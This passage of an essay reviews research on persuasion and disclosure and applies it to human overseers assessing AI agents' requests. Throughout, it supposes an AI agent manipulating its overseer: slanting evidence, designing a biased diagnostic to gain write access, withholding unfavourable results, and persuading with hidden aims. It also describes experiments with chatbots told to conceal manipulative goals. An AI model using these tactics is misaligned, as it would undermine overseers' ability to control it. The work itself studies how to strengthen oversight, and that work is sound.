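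Labelling paid content also tends to increase resistance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 sets of data from 61 papers and found that disclosing sponsorship worsened attitudes to the brand and reduced credibility. But a label doesn't guarantee recognition, because readers may overlook it. *#Sponsored* (Pergelova and Hachey, 2023) cites a study in which only 2% to 11% of people recognized adverts designed to look like ordinary articles. When so few people notice, the average effect of a label probably understates its effect on those who do.

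Pergelova and Hachey wanted to know why people who do recognize an advert sometimes fail to resist it. They ran focus groups and a survey about influencers, people with large social media followings who take payment to promote products. Three things weakened the connection between recognizing the intent and resisting it:

- Followers trusted the influencer.
- They were overconfident about their ability to understand and cope with influencer advertising.
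- They saw the influencer as open about the arrangement.

Surveys and focus groups cannot establish that these attitudes caused the lack of resistance. People who like an influencer might become more trusting because they want to keep watching. But trust seems a plausible obstacle in oversight too, since an engineer may have worked with the same agent for months and found nearly all its requests reasonable.

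Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson describe cases in which persuasion knowledge increases trust because the tactic seems fair. Part of knowing about persuasion is knowing which tactics honest sellers use. A customer who sees a money-back guarantee understands that the shop hopes to sell more, but may also find the offer reassuring, reasoning that a shop with bad products could not afford to make it.

People who recognize an attempt to persuade them shouldn't always resist it, and a fall in trust is a poor measure of good judgment. An agent that explains why it wants write access and points to logs the engineer can check is still trying to persuade. The engineer should probably trust it more than an agent that only says its request is urgent. The danger is that the engineer trusts the agent for being open and never checks the logs.

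### Thinking oneself immune

Overconfidence can also stop people from using defences they have already learned. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) trained people to distinguish adverts that relied on a genuine authority from those that relied on a bogus one, such as an actor dressed as an expert. After the training, the bogus adverts became less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive.

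Suspicion alone would have made both kinds of advert less persuasive, so the training apparently improved participants' sensitivity, at least for one tactic. The benefit lasted beyond the training session and carried over to adverts they had not seen before.

Participants in Sagarin and colleagues' study tended to think that deceptive adverts worked on other people and not on themselves. The training worked best when the researchers first showed participants that an advert had fooled them personally. Telling them about the danger in general terms worked less well, presumably because people who feel safe see no reason to apply a rule they think is for more gullible people.

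Overseers might be especially prone to this illusion. They know more about AI systems than most people and their job is to catch mistakes, so they may naturally assume that only less careful colleagues fall for a clever request. That confidence may be misplaced, since police officers, as noted earlier, detected lies no better than anyone else. An organisation could show overseers some of their own past errors before training them, though manipulative requests are much harder to define than adverts with fake experts. How far such training, including inoculation with weakened versions of a tactic, transfers to AI systems is a separate question.

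### When the source fades from memory

People who resist a message at first may be persuaded by it later. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and compared their opinions with those of soldiers who had not seen it. The film had a larger effect after nine weeks than after five days, although persuasion usually wears off. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect.

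In the usual explanation, a person reads a convincing message and learns a reason to discount it, such as that the writer is unreliable. At first, this reason roughly cancels out the message's effect. Over time, the person forgets the reason, or still knows it but no longer connects it with the topic. If they remember the arguments better than the reason for doubting them, the arguments regain some of their force.

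In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets, mostly from university students in the United States. Agreement with messages that people had reason to discount rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time, but so did agreement among people who had seen no message, so on average there was no true sleeper effect. The persuasive effect of messages with a credible source or another reason to accept them fell by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, while that of discounted messages did not fall.

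Discounting also did not remove all the initial persuasion. Immediately after a discounted message, people were 0.19 standard deviations closer to its position than people who had seen no message, and at the later measurement the difference was about 0.3.

A true rise appeared under narrower conditions:

- The message was persuasive enough to have an effect without the reason for discounting it.
- That reason was strong enough to suppress most of the effect at first.
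- People learned the reason after the message and not before it.
- They were able and motivated to think about the message, because they knew about the subject, cared about it or saw the message more than once.

When people were well placed to think about the message and were given a reason to distrust its source only afterwards, persuasion rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, clearly more than among people who had seen no message. The order probably matters because people who already distrust a source read its arguments with that in mind, whereas people who find out later have already thought the arguments through, and the new fact fades sooner.

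Most of this evidence comes from comparing studies that may have differed in other ways. But an experiment by Mazursky and Schul supports the idea that thinking about the message matters. They showed people an advert for a new car and then gave them a reason to disregard it. Persuasion rose over time by 0.59 standard deviations among participants who had been asked to imagine driving the car and to think about the advert's arguments. Participants without those instructions showed no such rise.

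Thinking hard about a message therefore helps people argue back if they know in advance that it will try to persuade them. If they learn this only afterwards, thinking hard can leave them remembering the arguments better than the reason to distrust those arguments, a drawback that the forewarning studies don't show.

The sleeper effect hardly matters for the engineer deciding at night whether to grant access, because the decision happens within minutes. It matters more for reviewers. Suppose a reviewer carefully studies an AI system's argument for giving agents wider permissions, then sets it aside when a colleague reports that the system slanted the evidence. A month later, when the company revises its permissions policy, the reviewer finds the case for wider access stronger than it seemed at the time, but doesn't remember where it came from. This example fits the conditions for the sleeper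 effect because the reviewer is knowledgeable and motivated, and learned about the slant after studying the argument, although nobody in these studies was reviewing an AI system.

Recognition appears to protect people less once they forget their reason for discounting a message. In 11 datasets that recorded whether people remembered that reason, the sleeper effect was smaller where more people did. A few weeks after a message from an untrustworthy source, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the source just before asking for their opinions again. Persuasion fell slightly in that group and rose slightly among those who got no reminder. Neither change was reliable on its own, but both were in the direction expected if forgetting weakens the protection.

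## Does knowing that an AI is trying to persuade weaken its effect?

An overseer could know that a message comes from an AI, that the AI has an aim, or which tactic it is using. For example, an engineer reading an AI agent's request knows that an AI wrote it, but may not know that the agent is trying to keep its new permissions after the repair, or notice that a particular sentence is meant to rush the decision. Experimenters have given people each kind of knowledge, sometimes in combination, and measured how much the AI still persuaded them.

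### Labels that name the author

Lawmakers have mostly required disclosure of authorship. Since August 2026, for example, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot.

Early research gave some reason to expect that labelling text as AI-generated would make it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Teigen and colleagues in which such labels could reduce the impact of political arguments. Other researchers found that people preferred news, health messages and charity appeals that they believed a human had written. But most of those studies asked what people thought of a text, and readers can think poorly of a text and still be persuaded by it.

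In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how much readers agreed with the policy a message argued for. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The experimenters told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

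The labels changed who people thought had written the message. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that an AI was the author. But the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the message was. People who saw it moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a plausible range from about 2 points less to 2 points more. If the label had halved the message's effect, the difference would have been easy to detect.

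People's views moved about 1 point less when they thought an AI had written the message than when they thought a human expert had, and nearly 2 points less among those who believed the labels. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. Older participants, however, responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

GPT-4o's messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may explain why the author label hardly mattered. The strength of an argument about drug prices doesn't depend on who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that an AI label might reduce persuasion more if the message were personal and sounded human, but they didn't test this.

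Labels also failed to reduce persuasion in live conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults chatted with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label before and during the chat. The label was redundant because 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% misremembered seeing one.

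That explanation doesn't fit the readers in Gallegos and colleagues' study, most of whom would not have guessed the author without the label. Apparently people can learn that an AI wrote something and see no reason to believe it less. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study in which labels on synthetic social media posts similarly changed beliefs about AI involvement but had little effect on how people engaged with the posts. So knowing that the agent is an AI probably does very little to protect the engineer, at least when the agent gives reasons.

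### Warnings about the aim

A third group in the British experiment saw the same AI label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which specified the position it would argue for and the method it would use, and told it to hide its goal. This group's support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. The chatbot was identical for all three groups and had no information about which group a person was in, so the disclosure must have caused the difference.

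Participants who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. They were not significantly angrier, and anger was near the bottom of the scale in every group. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they didn't resist by disengaging. These results fit the evidence from human persuaders that warnings work mainly through counterarguing rather than reactance. They don't prove that mechanism, because participants reported their thoughts and feelings after giving their final opinions.

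Learning of the AI's aim halved persuasion, a difference of only 0.25 standard deviations. This is somewhat less than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for warnings about opposing messages from human persuaders. On this evidence, people respond to learning an AI's aim much as they do to learning a human's.

The disclosure in that experiment depended on the chatbot having written instructions. If a model picked up an unwanted aim during training, there would be no instruction to show the overseer. A general warning doesn't require one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people only that AI models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. From two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they estimate that such warnings cut persuasion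 by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, which made no detectable difference. Compared with no warning, support moved 3.2 points less with the general warning and 3.5 points less with the added detail. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the detail, but participants could presumably tell which side the chatbot was on after a message or two anyway, as in the experiments that Wood and Quinn reviewed.

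The 48% figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while people who received no warning moved by about 8 points on average. That reduction looks more like a quarter than a half, though the two calculations weight the experiments differently and need not agree. The percentages may also be too low. The chatbots usually argued against a person's starting position, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a question twice. Some of the movement without a warning may therefore have been this drift rather than persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it. The warnings do seem to have helped, but the size of the reduction is too uncertain to rely on any particular fraction.

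#### A warning that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings on a less obvious kind of influence. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they built a writing tool that suggested the next few words of an essay. In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education, some with suggestions that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, people who had these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than people who wrote without help. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text shifted towards that position. Reading a list of the same arguments before writing had a weaker effect.

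A second experiment had 1,097 people write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. They warned some participants about the tool's bias before writing and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

It isn't clear why a warning worked against a chatbot and failed against autocomplete. The reason may be that a chatbot makes arguments a person can answer, while autocomplete suggests phrases in the middle of the writer's own sentence. Williams-Ceci mentions three ways writing might change someone's mind. People might adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have the tool's side of the issue more readily in mind. None of these requires the writer to trust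 the tool, so a reason to distrust it might not interfere with them.

Attention could also be part of the explanation. Warnings about human persuaders stopped working when people had something else to do, and writing an essay takes a lot of concentration. Whatever the explanation, reviewers who write their assessments in software that finishes their sentences could know that the tool is biased and still drift towards its view. The "Sponsored" labels in the book-choice study similarly gave people relevant information but did not clearly help.

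#### Resisting the truth

These results do not show that warnings improve judgement. The chatbot in the British experiment had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the people who resisted it may have been resisting good arguments. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that the warning did not simply put them off the technology. But they did not test whether warned people still accepted sound advice, which they list as future work.

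Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find. Someone who reads that a chatbot will try to change their mind might be reluctant to admit that it succeeded. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment partly addresses this by asking participants to decide which of two charities should receive a $100 donation, but that answer was one of five averaged into a single score.

### Flags during the conversation

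Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further and told people what the AI was doing while it was doing it. Their 488 participants in the United States chose an everyday topic and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, adapted from the one in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had a harmful hidden aim. For example, it might use tactics such as flattery or appeals to authority to nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

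After the third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and marks appeared on earlier replies that contained a manipulative tactic. From then on, each manipulative reply carried a small tag for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked on a reply could see the relevant phrase highlighted, the tactic's name, its hidden aim, and an explanation of how it might be influencing them. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 participants had an ordinary chat window.

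Beliefs moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's aim without the flags and 3.30 points with them, a reduction of 78%. The difference was 12 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 16, and Smith and colleagues found no sign that it varied across the eight topics. The flags arrived when the conversation was already well under way, so people can evidently recover from a few manipulative replies if they find out soon enough.

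The flags also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, agreement that it had good intentions was 5.02 without flags and 3.51 with them. Ratings of how ethical and reliable it was fell by similar amounts. Plans to follow its advice fell less, by 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.84 for trust in its intentions. *Sensed but Not Told* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where disclosure changed people's opinions of AI content more readily than what they chose to read or share.

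At the end, the experimenters told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | No flags | Flags | No flags, after being told | Flags, after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 | 3.93 | 3.15 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | 5.28 | 5.85 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 3.70 | 4.09 | 3.29 |
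| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 2.81 |

People who had seen no flags became more sceptical once they learned the truth, but they still rated the advice more favourably and were more inclined to act on it than people who had seen flags during the conversation. An engineer who learns the next morning that an agent's request was manipulative may therefore remain more persuaded by the agent's reasoning than one who was warned at the time.

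#### What people did with the flags

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that people wrote in the flagged conversations. About 40% showed no resistance, and many of those were further requests for advice. In 28% of messages, people disputed what the chatbot had told them, for instance by questioning its logic or explaining that the advice did not fit their circumstances. In 24%, they tried to steer the chatbot by asking for other options or for something more specific.

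They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of messages, even though the screen showed them those motives. They told it to stop manipulating them in only 0.4%.

People who disputed the chatbot's content more often tended to move less towards its aim, and people who offered no resistance tended to move more. Confronting its motives had no reliable connection with which way people moved, so it doesn't seem to be the way to resist. These are only correlations, and people who were never going to agree may have argued more. Still, an engineer probably does better by asking to see the failed repair logs than by asking the agent whether it is being manipulative.

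People also grew about 11 points more confident in their opinions after talking with a manipulative chatbot, whether or not the conversation was flagged. Overseers who feel more certain after questioning an agent shouldn't take this as evidence that they have recognized its manipulation.

#### Perfect information

The flags worked under conditions that overseers are unlikely to have in practice. Smith and colleagues had the chatbot plan each reply before writing it, including which tactic to use and which hidden aim to serve, and they took the flags directly from that plan. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they have almost perfect information about a manipulator. A real monitoring system would have to infer the tactics from the text, and the one the researchers tried to build performed poorly. An AI system that was hiding its aims would probably not provide an honest plan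 either.

The flags also gave participants three kinds of information at once: that the chatbot could be manipulative, what it was trying to achieve, and which tactic it was using. Any of these could have produced most of the effect. In particular, the opening notice resembled Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which was effective without naming any tactics. Since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment can't show whether flags on an honest chatbot's replies would have turned people against good advice.

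*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that used a separate AI model to flag manipulative replies, though imperfectly, including flattery and favouritism towards particular brands. 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes behaved in these ways. People followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time without the tool, and 53.7% of the time when it warned them as a manipulative reply appeared.

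Two other versions of the tool did not significantly reduce how often people followed the recommendations. One briefed people about manipulation tactics before the conversation. The other required a written response to each live warning, and people in that group followed the recommendations at a rate of 63.0%. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed smaller benefits. But the results suggest that making people reflect harder on a warning isn't an obvious improvement over just showing it to them.

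The successful warnings did not make people noticeably better at recognizing manipulation. Participants could flag replies themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who received the live warnings did not report significantly more awareness afterwards than other participants. Perhaps they saw no need to flag what the tool had already caught, or the warnings may have made them hesitate over a recommendation without giving them much idea of what was wrong with it.

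Recognizing a tactic more often also did not make people much more likely to resist it. People flagged 14.0% of replies in which the chatbot pretended to have human feelings or experiences, the highest rate for any tactic, compared with 4.0% of replies that used flattery. But they followed the recommendations at nearly the same rate in both cases, 73.3% and 77.0%. Whether an overseer points out manipulation is therefore a poor measure of how well they resist it.

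### Catching the AI in a mistake

People can also become suspicious without a warning if they deal with the same AI repeatedly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some had a chat partner who tried to talk them into a particular answer. The partner was either another person, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

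All the participants who took the quiz with a partner knew that the partner could be a human or an AI and that its input might not be helpful. They still chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants got 55.1% of the questions right, while people who took the quiz alone got 70.2%. This mild warning and being paid for correct answers did not prevent a large drop in accuracy.

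Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost roughly 1 point with each question, finishing about 4 points ahead. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the first experiment's human persuaders and lost 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders stayed about equally persuasive throughout.

The decline was larger when Claude argued for wrong answers (1.58 points per question) than when it argued for right ones (0.45 points, too small to distinguish from chance). So people seem to have become better at telling Claude's good advice from its bad advice, which the warning experiments can't show.

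Liu and colleagues found that after participants had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They also became less willing to follow DeepSeek after catching it this way, but catching a human persuader made no significant difference. People may see a human's mistake as a single mistake and an AI's as a sign of how it works, but the study didn't ask participants about this.

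The researchers also suggest that the AI's style gave it away. An automated count showed many more repeated rhetorical habits in the AI's messages than in the human ones, and people may have come to see these as tactics. But repetition alone would not easily explain why resistance grew mainly against wrong answers. These analyses were also exploratory, and the models are old by current standards, so newer ones might repeat themselves less.

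The finding is encouraging for overseers if they can catch the AI misleading them. Participants had several chances to do so, because the AI argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions, but they could catch it only when they felt sure of the answer. An engineer who knows the payments system well might spot a false claim about it and trust the agent less from then on. But if the agent has made hundreds of honest requests and one misleading one, its track record will encourage the engineer to believe it.

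### From crowdworkers to overseers

Of the things people might know about a persuasive AI, its aim has the best evidence of helping them resist. Learning that the source was an AI had no measurable effect in the two experiments that tested it properly. Learning that the AI might be trying to persuade them, even without details, helped people resist a chatbot but not a biased writing tool. Real-time flags may help more. DISARM had the largest effect, but it disclosed both the aim and the tactics, and nobody has compared it with a simple warning on the same task. *AI Watchdog* comes closest to testing knowledge of tactics, in a small experiment where one of four designs worked.

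Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who take online studies for small payments. Professional overseers should be better at resisting persuasion in some ways. Arguing back takes knowledge, and the engineer knows far more about databases than most participants knew about the policies they discussed. Smith and colleagues deliberately gave people topics on which they had weak opinions and low confidence. Participants also had to send a minimum number of messages, whereas an engineer can end the conversation, check the logs or ask a colleague.

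Experience with AI is less likely to distinguish overseers from the participants in the DISARM experiment. More than half of those participants used AI daily or almost daily, and most rated their understanding of it highly. They still moved 15 points when they had no flags.

The crowdworkers also had other advantages over overseers. Their warnings were new to them, and they had only one conversation to think about. An overseer might see the same notice on every request for months, and people tend to stop noticing repeated warnings. Some people who tested an early version of DISARM for Smith and colleagues thought repeated warnings could become a burden. Suspicion was also unusually safe in the experiments. Except in the quiz, which mixed good and bad advice, the AI systems that people learned about really were trying to sway them, whereas most requests that reach an engineer are honest.

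The direction of these results probably carries over to overseers, since warnings about human persuaders have worked in much the same way for decades. The percentages probably don't carry over, because they measure how far people's opinions moved after one conversation, whereas an overseer has to decide whether to approve a request.

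## Why can someone who knows the speaker's motive still be moved?

In the British experiment, telling people what a chatbot was after halved its effect, but those people still moved by about 6 points. Some of the remaining effect may have occurred because people knew the motive but failed to act on it. But even a listener who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the speaker wants can be moved, as a well-known example from economics shows.

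### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The judge only wants to get the verdict right and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without more evidence she would acquit everyone.

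The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. If his investigation always revealed the truth, he would win convictions in 30% of cases. He wins more with a less accurate investigation that always flags a guilty defendant but also flags an innocent one with probability 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, this inquiry flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the inquiry to get as many convictions as possible.

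| Out of 100 defendants | Guilty and convicted | Innocent and convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inquiry | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's inquiry | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| An inquiry that always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge reasons correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with, and they do. She is at 50% in six cases out of ten and at zero in the other four (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The rule doesn't directly limit how often she reaches the point of convicting, so the prosecutor gains convictions by bringing as many cases as he can just up to that point. He loses nothing in the other cases, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

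She is also right exactly as often as before. Without the inquiry she wrongly acquits 30 guilty people, and with it she wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones, so she gets 70 verdicts right either way. A speaker can thus change what a listener does, very often and in the speaker's favour, without leaving the listener any worse off by her own standard. (The 30 innocent people in prison would presumably use a different standard.)

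The judge's standard of proof does limit the prosecutor. His highest possible conviction rate is the prior chance of guilt divided by the probability of guilt she requires to convict, or 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If she thought convicting an innocent person was nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one, she would require 90%, and he could win at most about 33 convictions per hundred cases, 30 of them of guilty people, even though her opinion of his motives would be the same.

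The engineer could be in a similar position. Suppose that the agent wants write access on every repair but needs it on only 30% of them, and that the engineer approves whenever the odds of a real need are at least even. The agent could get access on 60% of repairs, while reporting every result faithfully, by choosing a diagnostic that never misses a real need but often indicates a need when there is none. If needless write access is much more dangerous than a delayed repair, the engineer should set the threshold well above even odds.

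The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when the listener has a limited set of options and the speaker could have some information worth sharing, the speaker can almost always gain from some inquiry.

### If the prosecutor can cheat

The example assumes that the judge knows how the inquiry works and hears its true result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this assumption is less demanding than it looks, because the outcome is the same if the prosecutor may withhold results, as long as the judge can verify whatever he reports and knows which inquiry he ran. Some real institutions come close to these conditions. American prosecutors have to hand over important evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. The 60% is also the most that the prosecutor could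 get from a rational judge under any rules of communication.

If the prosecutor could report anything he liked, he would announce guilt every time. The judge would learn nothing from the announcement and would go back to acquitting everyone, so he would gain nothing. In this case, knowing his motive protects her completely.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses the cases in between, where someone acting on a report cannot tell whether an interested party has tampered with it. Suppose the prosecutor replaces the inquiry's result with a finding of guilt in one case out of ten. The old inquiry would then produce 64 flags per hundred defendants, only 30 of them for guilty people, so a flag would mean a 47% chance of guilt. A judge who knew about the tampering would stop convicting. To persuade her again, he would have to run a more accurate inquiry that flagged about 37% of innocent defendants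 instead of 43%, which would restore his 60 convictions per hundred defendants. If he tampered in more than three cases out of seven, no inquiry would be accurate enough to convince her.

A judge who didn't know about the tampering would convict all 64 and get only 66 verdicts right, fewer than if she had heard no evidence. She knows throughout what the prosecutor wants, so her mistake is about how the evidence came to her. An overseer can easily make the same mistake. The engineer may have a fair idea of what the agent is after but not know which diagnostics it ran, how often they are wrong, or whether its summary matches their output.

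### What silence gives away

Knowing the motive is more useful when a speaker can leave things out but cannot lie. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a fully sceptical listener can avoid being misled by a biased speaker's omissions in this situation. Suppose an agent has tested its planned repair and received a score from 1 to 5, which it can show to the engineer or withhold. The engineer can verify any score the agent shows.

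If the engineer treated a missing score as a 3, the average, an agent with a 4 or 5 would do better by showing its score. A missing score would then have to be a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an agent with a 3 would show its score too. An agent with a 2 would then show its score rather than let the engineer suspect a 1. Only the worst score stays hidden, and the engineer can infer it from the agent's motive, because an agent that wants approval would have shown a better score if it had one.

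The argument doesn't apply to evidence that nobody collected. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model hides nothing. He gets extra convictions by ordering an investigation that doesn't separate the innocent from the guilty very well, and a judge who is suspicious of silence still can't learn what a better investigation would have shown.

People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender held information and could either reveal it to a receiver or keep quiet. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average.

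Overseers rarely get that kind of feedback. To learn how to interpret the agent's silences, the engineer would need to find out many times afterwards what it had left out.

### When speakers admit a conflict of interest

Professionals often have to tell clients about a conflict of interest, such as a bonus for selling a particular fund. The client then knows the motive, but still has to work out how much it has distorted the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to test how well people do this. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details.

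The 147 participants were students. Some saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and then estimated what it was worth, earning more for accurate answers. Others acted as advisers, who examined the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. In one condition, the experimenters paid advisers more when the estimators' answers were accurate. In the other two, they paid advisers more when the estimators' answers were high. They disclosed this incentive to estimators in only one of those two conditions, in a note in large type below the advice.

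The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested $16.48 when their interests matched the estimator's, $20.16 when they had a hidden conflict, and $24.16 when the estimator knew about the conflict. Their advice exceeded the private estimates they recorded by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by more than $7 when it was disclosed.

So disclosure made the advice worse. Estimators would have had to discount the advice by about another $4 to cancel out the extra exaggeration, but Cain and colleagues found that people generally discounted too little. They suggest that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, and may feel entitled to exaggerate once listeners have been warned. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined both mechanisms. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study markets in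 which advisers had a good name to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still do harm.

The strategic reason might also apply to AI systems, though it would be odd to attribute a guilty conscience to one. If raters routinely discounted a model's confident claims, training could reward even more confident ones. None of these experiments tested this.

#### Numbers that stick

People discount too little partly because they struggle to ignore a figure once they have considered it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that this person wanted them to answer too low. They told other students that the suggestion was random, or gave them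 only a vague warning. Accurate answers improved the students' chances of winning $100.

Students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the disclosures made no detectable difference. With about 28 students for each kind of disclosure, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, some of the students knew that someone was trying to mislead them and in which direction.

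Cain describes a mock trial with the same pattern. The median award was $15 million when a plaintiff's lawyer suggested damages of $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer suggested $50 million to $150 million. Everyone knows that a plaintiff's lawyer wants a large award, and the judge had instructed the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. An agent's estimate of how many customers will lose data overnight might influence an engineer in the same way.

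Some experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratory studies that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The successful chatbot warnings closely fit this description, particularly the flags in DISARM. An overseer is more likely to know only that the agent would benefit from approval.

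#### Following advice one doesn't trust

Even a listener who correctly discounts advice may follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired 240 members of the public as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Choosers could see the full list of prizes, so they didn't depend on the adviser for information. In the conditions with a conflict of interest, the adviser got a roll only if the chooser picked die B.

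When advisers didn't disclose that they gained if the chooser picked die B, 42% of choosers picked it, though it was the worse die. When advisers disclosed this in writing, 76% did. Among choosers whose advisers had recommended die B, those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it more awkward to refuse. They had evidently taken the disclosure as a request. With prizes worth more than twice as much, the figures were 30% and 75%, so the effect does not depend on very low stakes.

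The pressure eased when the adviser was less involved. When choosers learned of the conflict from their written instructions, 53% picked the worse die, compared with 75% when they learned of it from the adviser, although trust was about the same. Sah and colleagues also found less pressure when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

Refusing advice can also look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which people who knew of an adviser's conflict of interest worried that turning down the advice would signal distrust. Disclosure sometimes raises trust. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018), readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and found the blogger more persuasive, though less so if they stopped to think about it. *The paradox of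 disclosure* (Sah, 2023) treats the social pressure and the impression of expertise as separate ways disclosure can backfire.

The dice results can't be applied directly to software, because the adviser stood there watching and would go home without a prize if the chooser refused. An engineer working alone with an agent may feel none of that awkwardness, although the colleague who built the agent might create some by asking why the engineer keeps refusing it.

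### A motive is weak evidence against a good argument

People in the coin-jar and dice experiments should have resisted more, but listeners shouldn't automatically reject what they hear from speakers who have a stake in the outcome. Knowing a speaker's motive helps listeners decide whether to take the speaker's word for something. It helps much less in judging reasons that listeners can examine for themselves.

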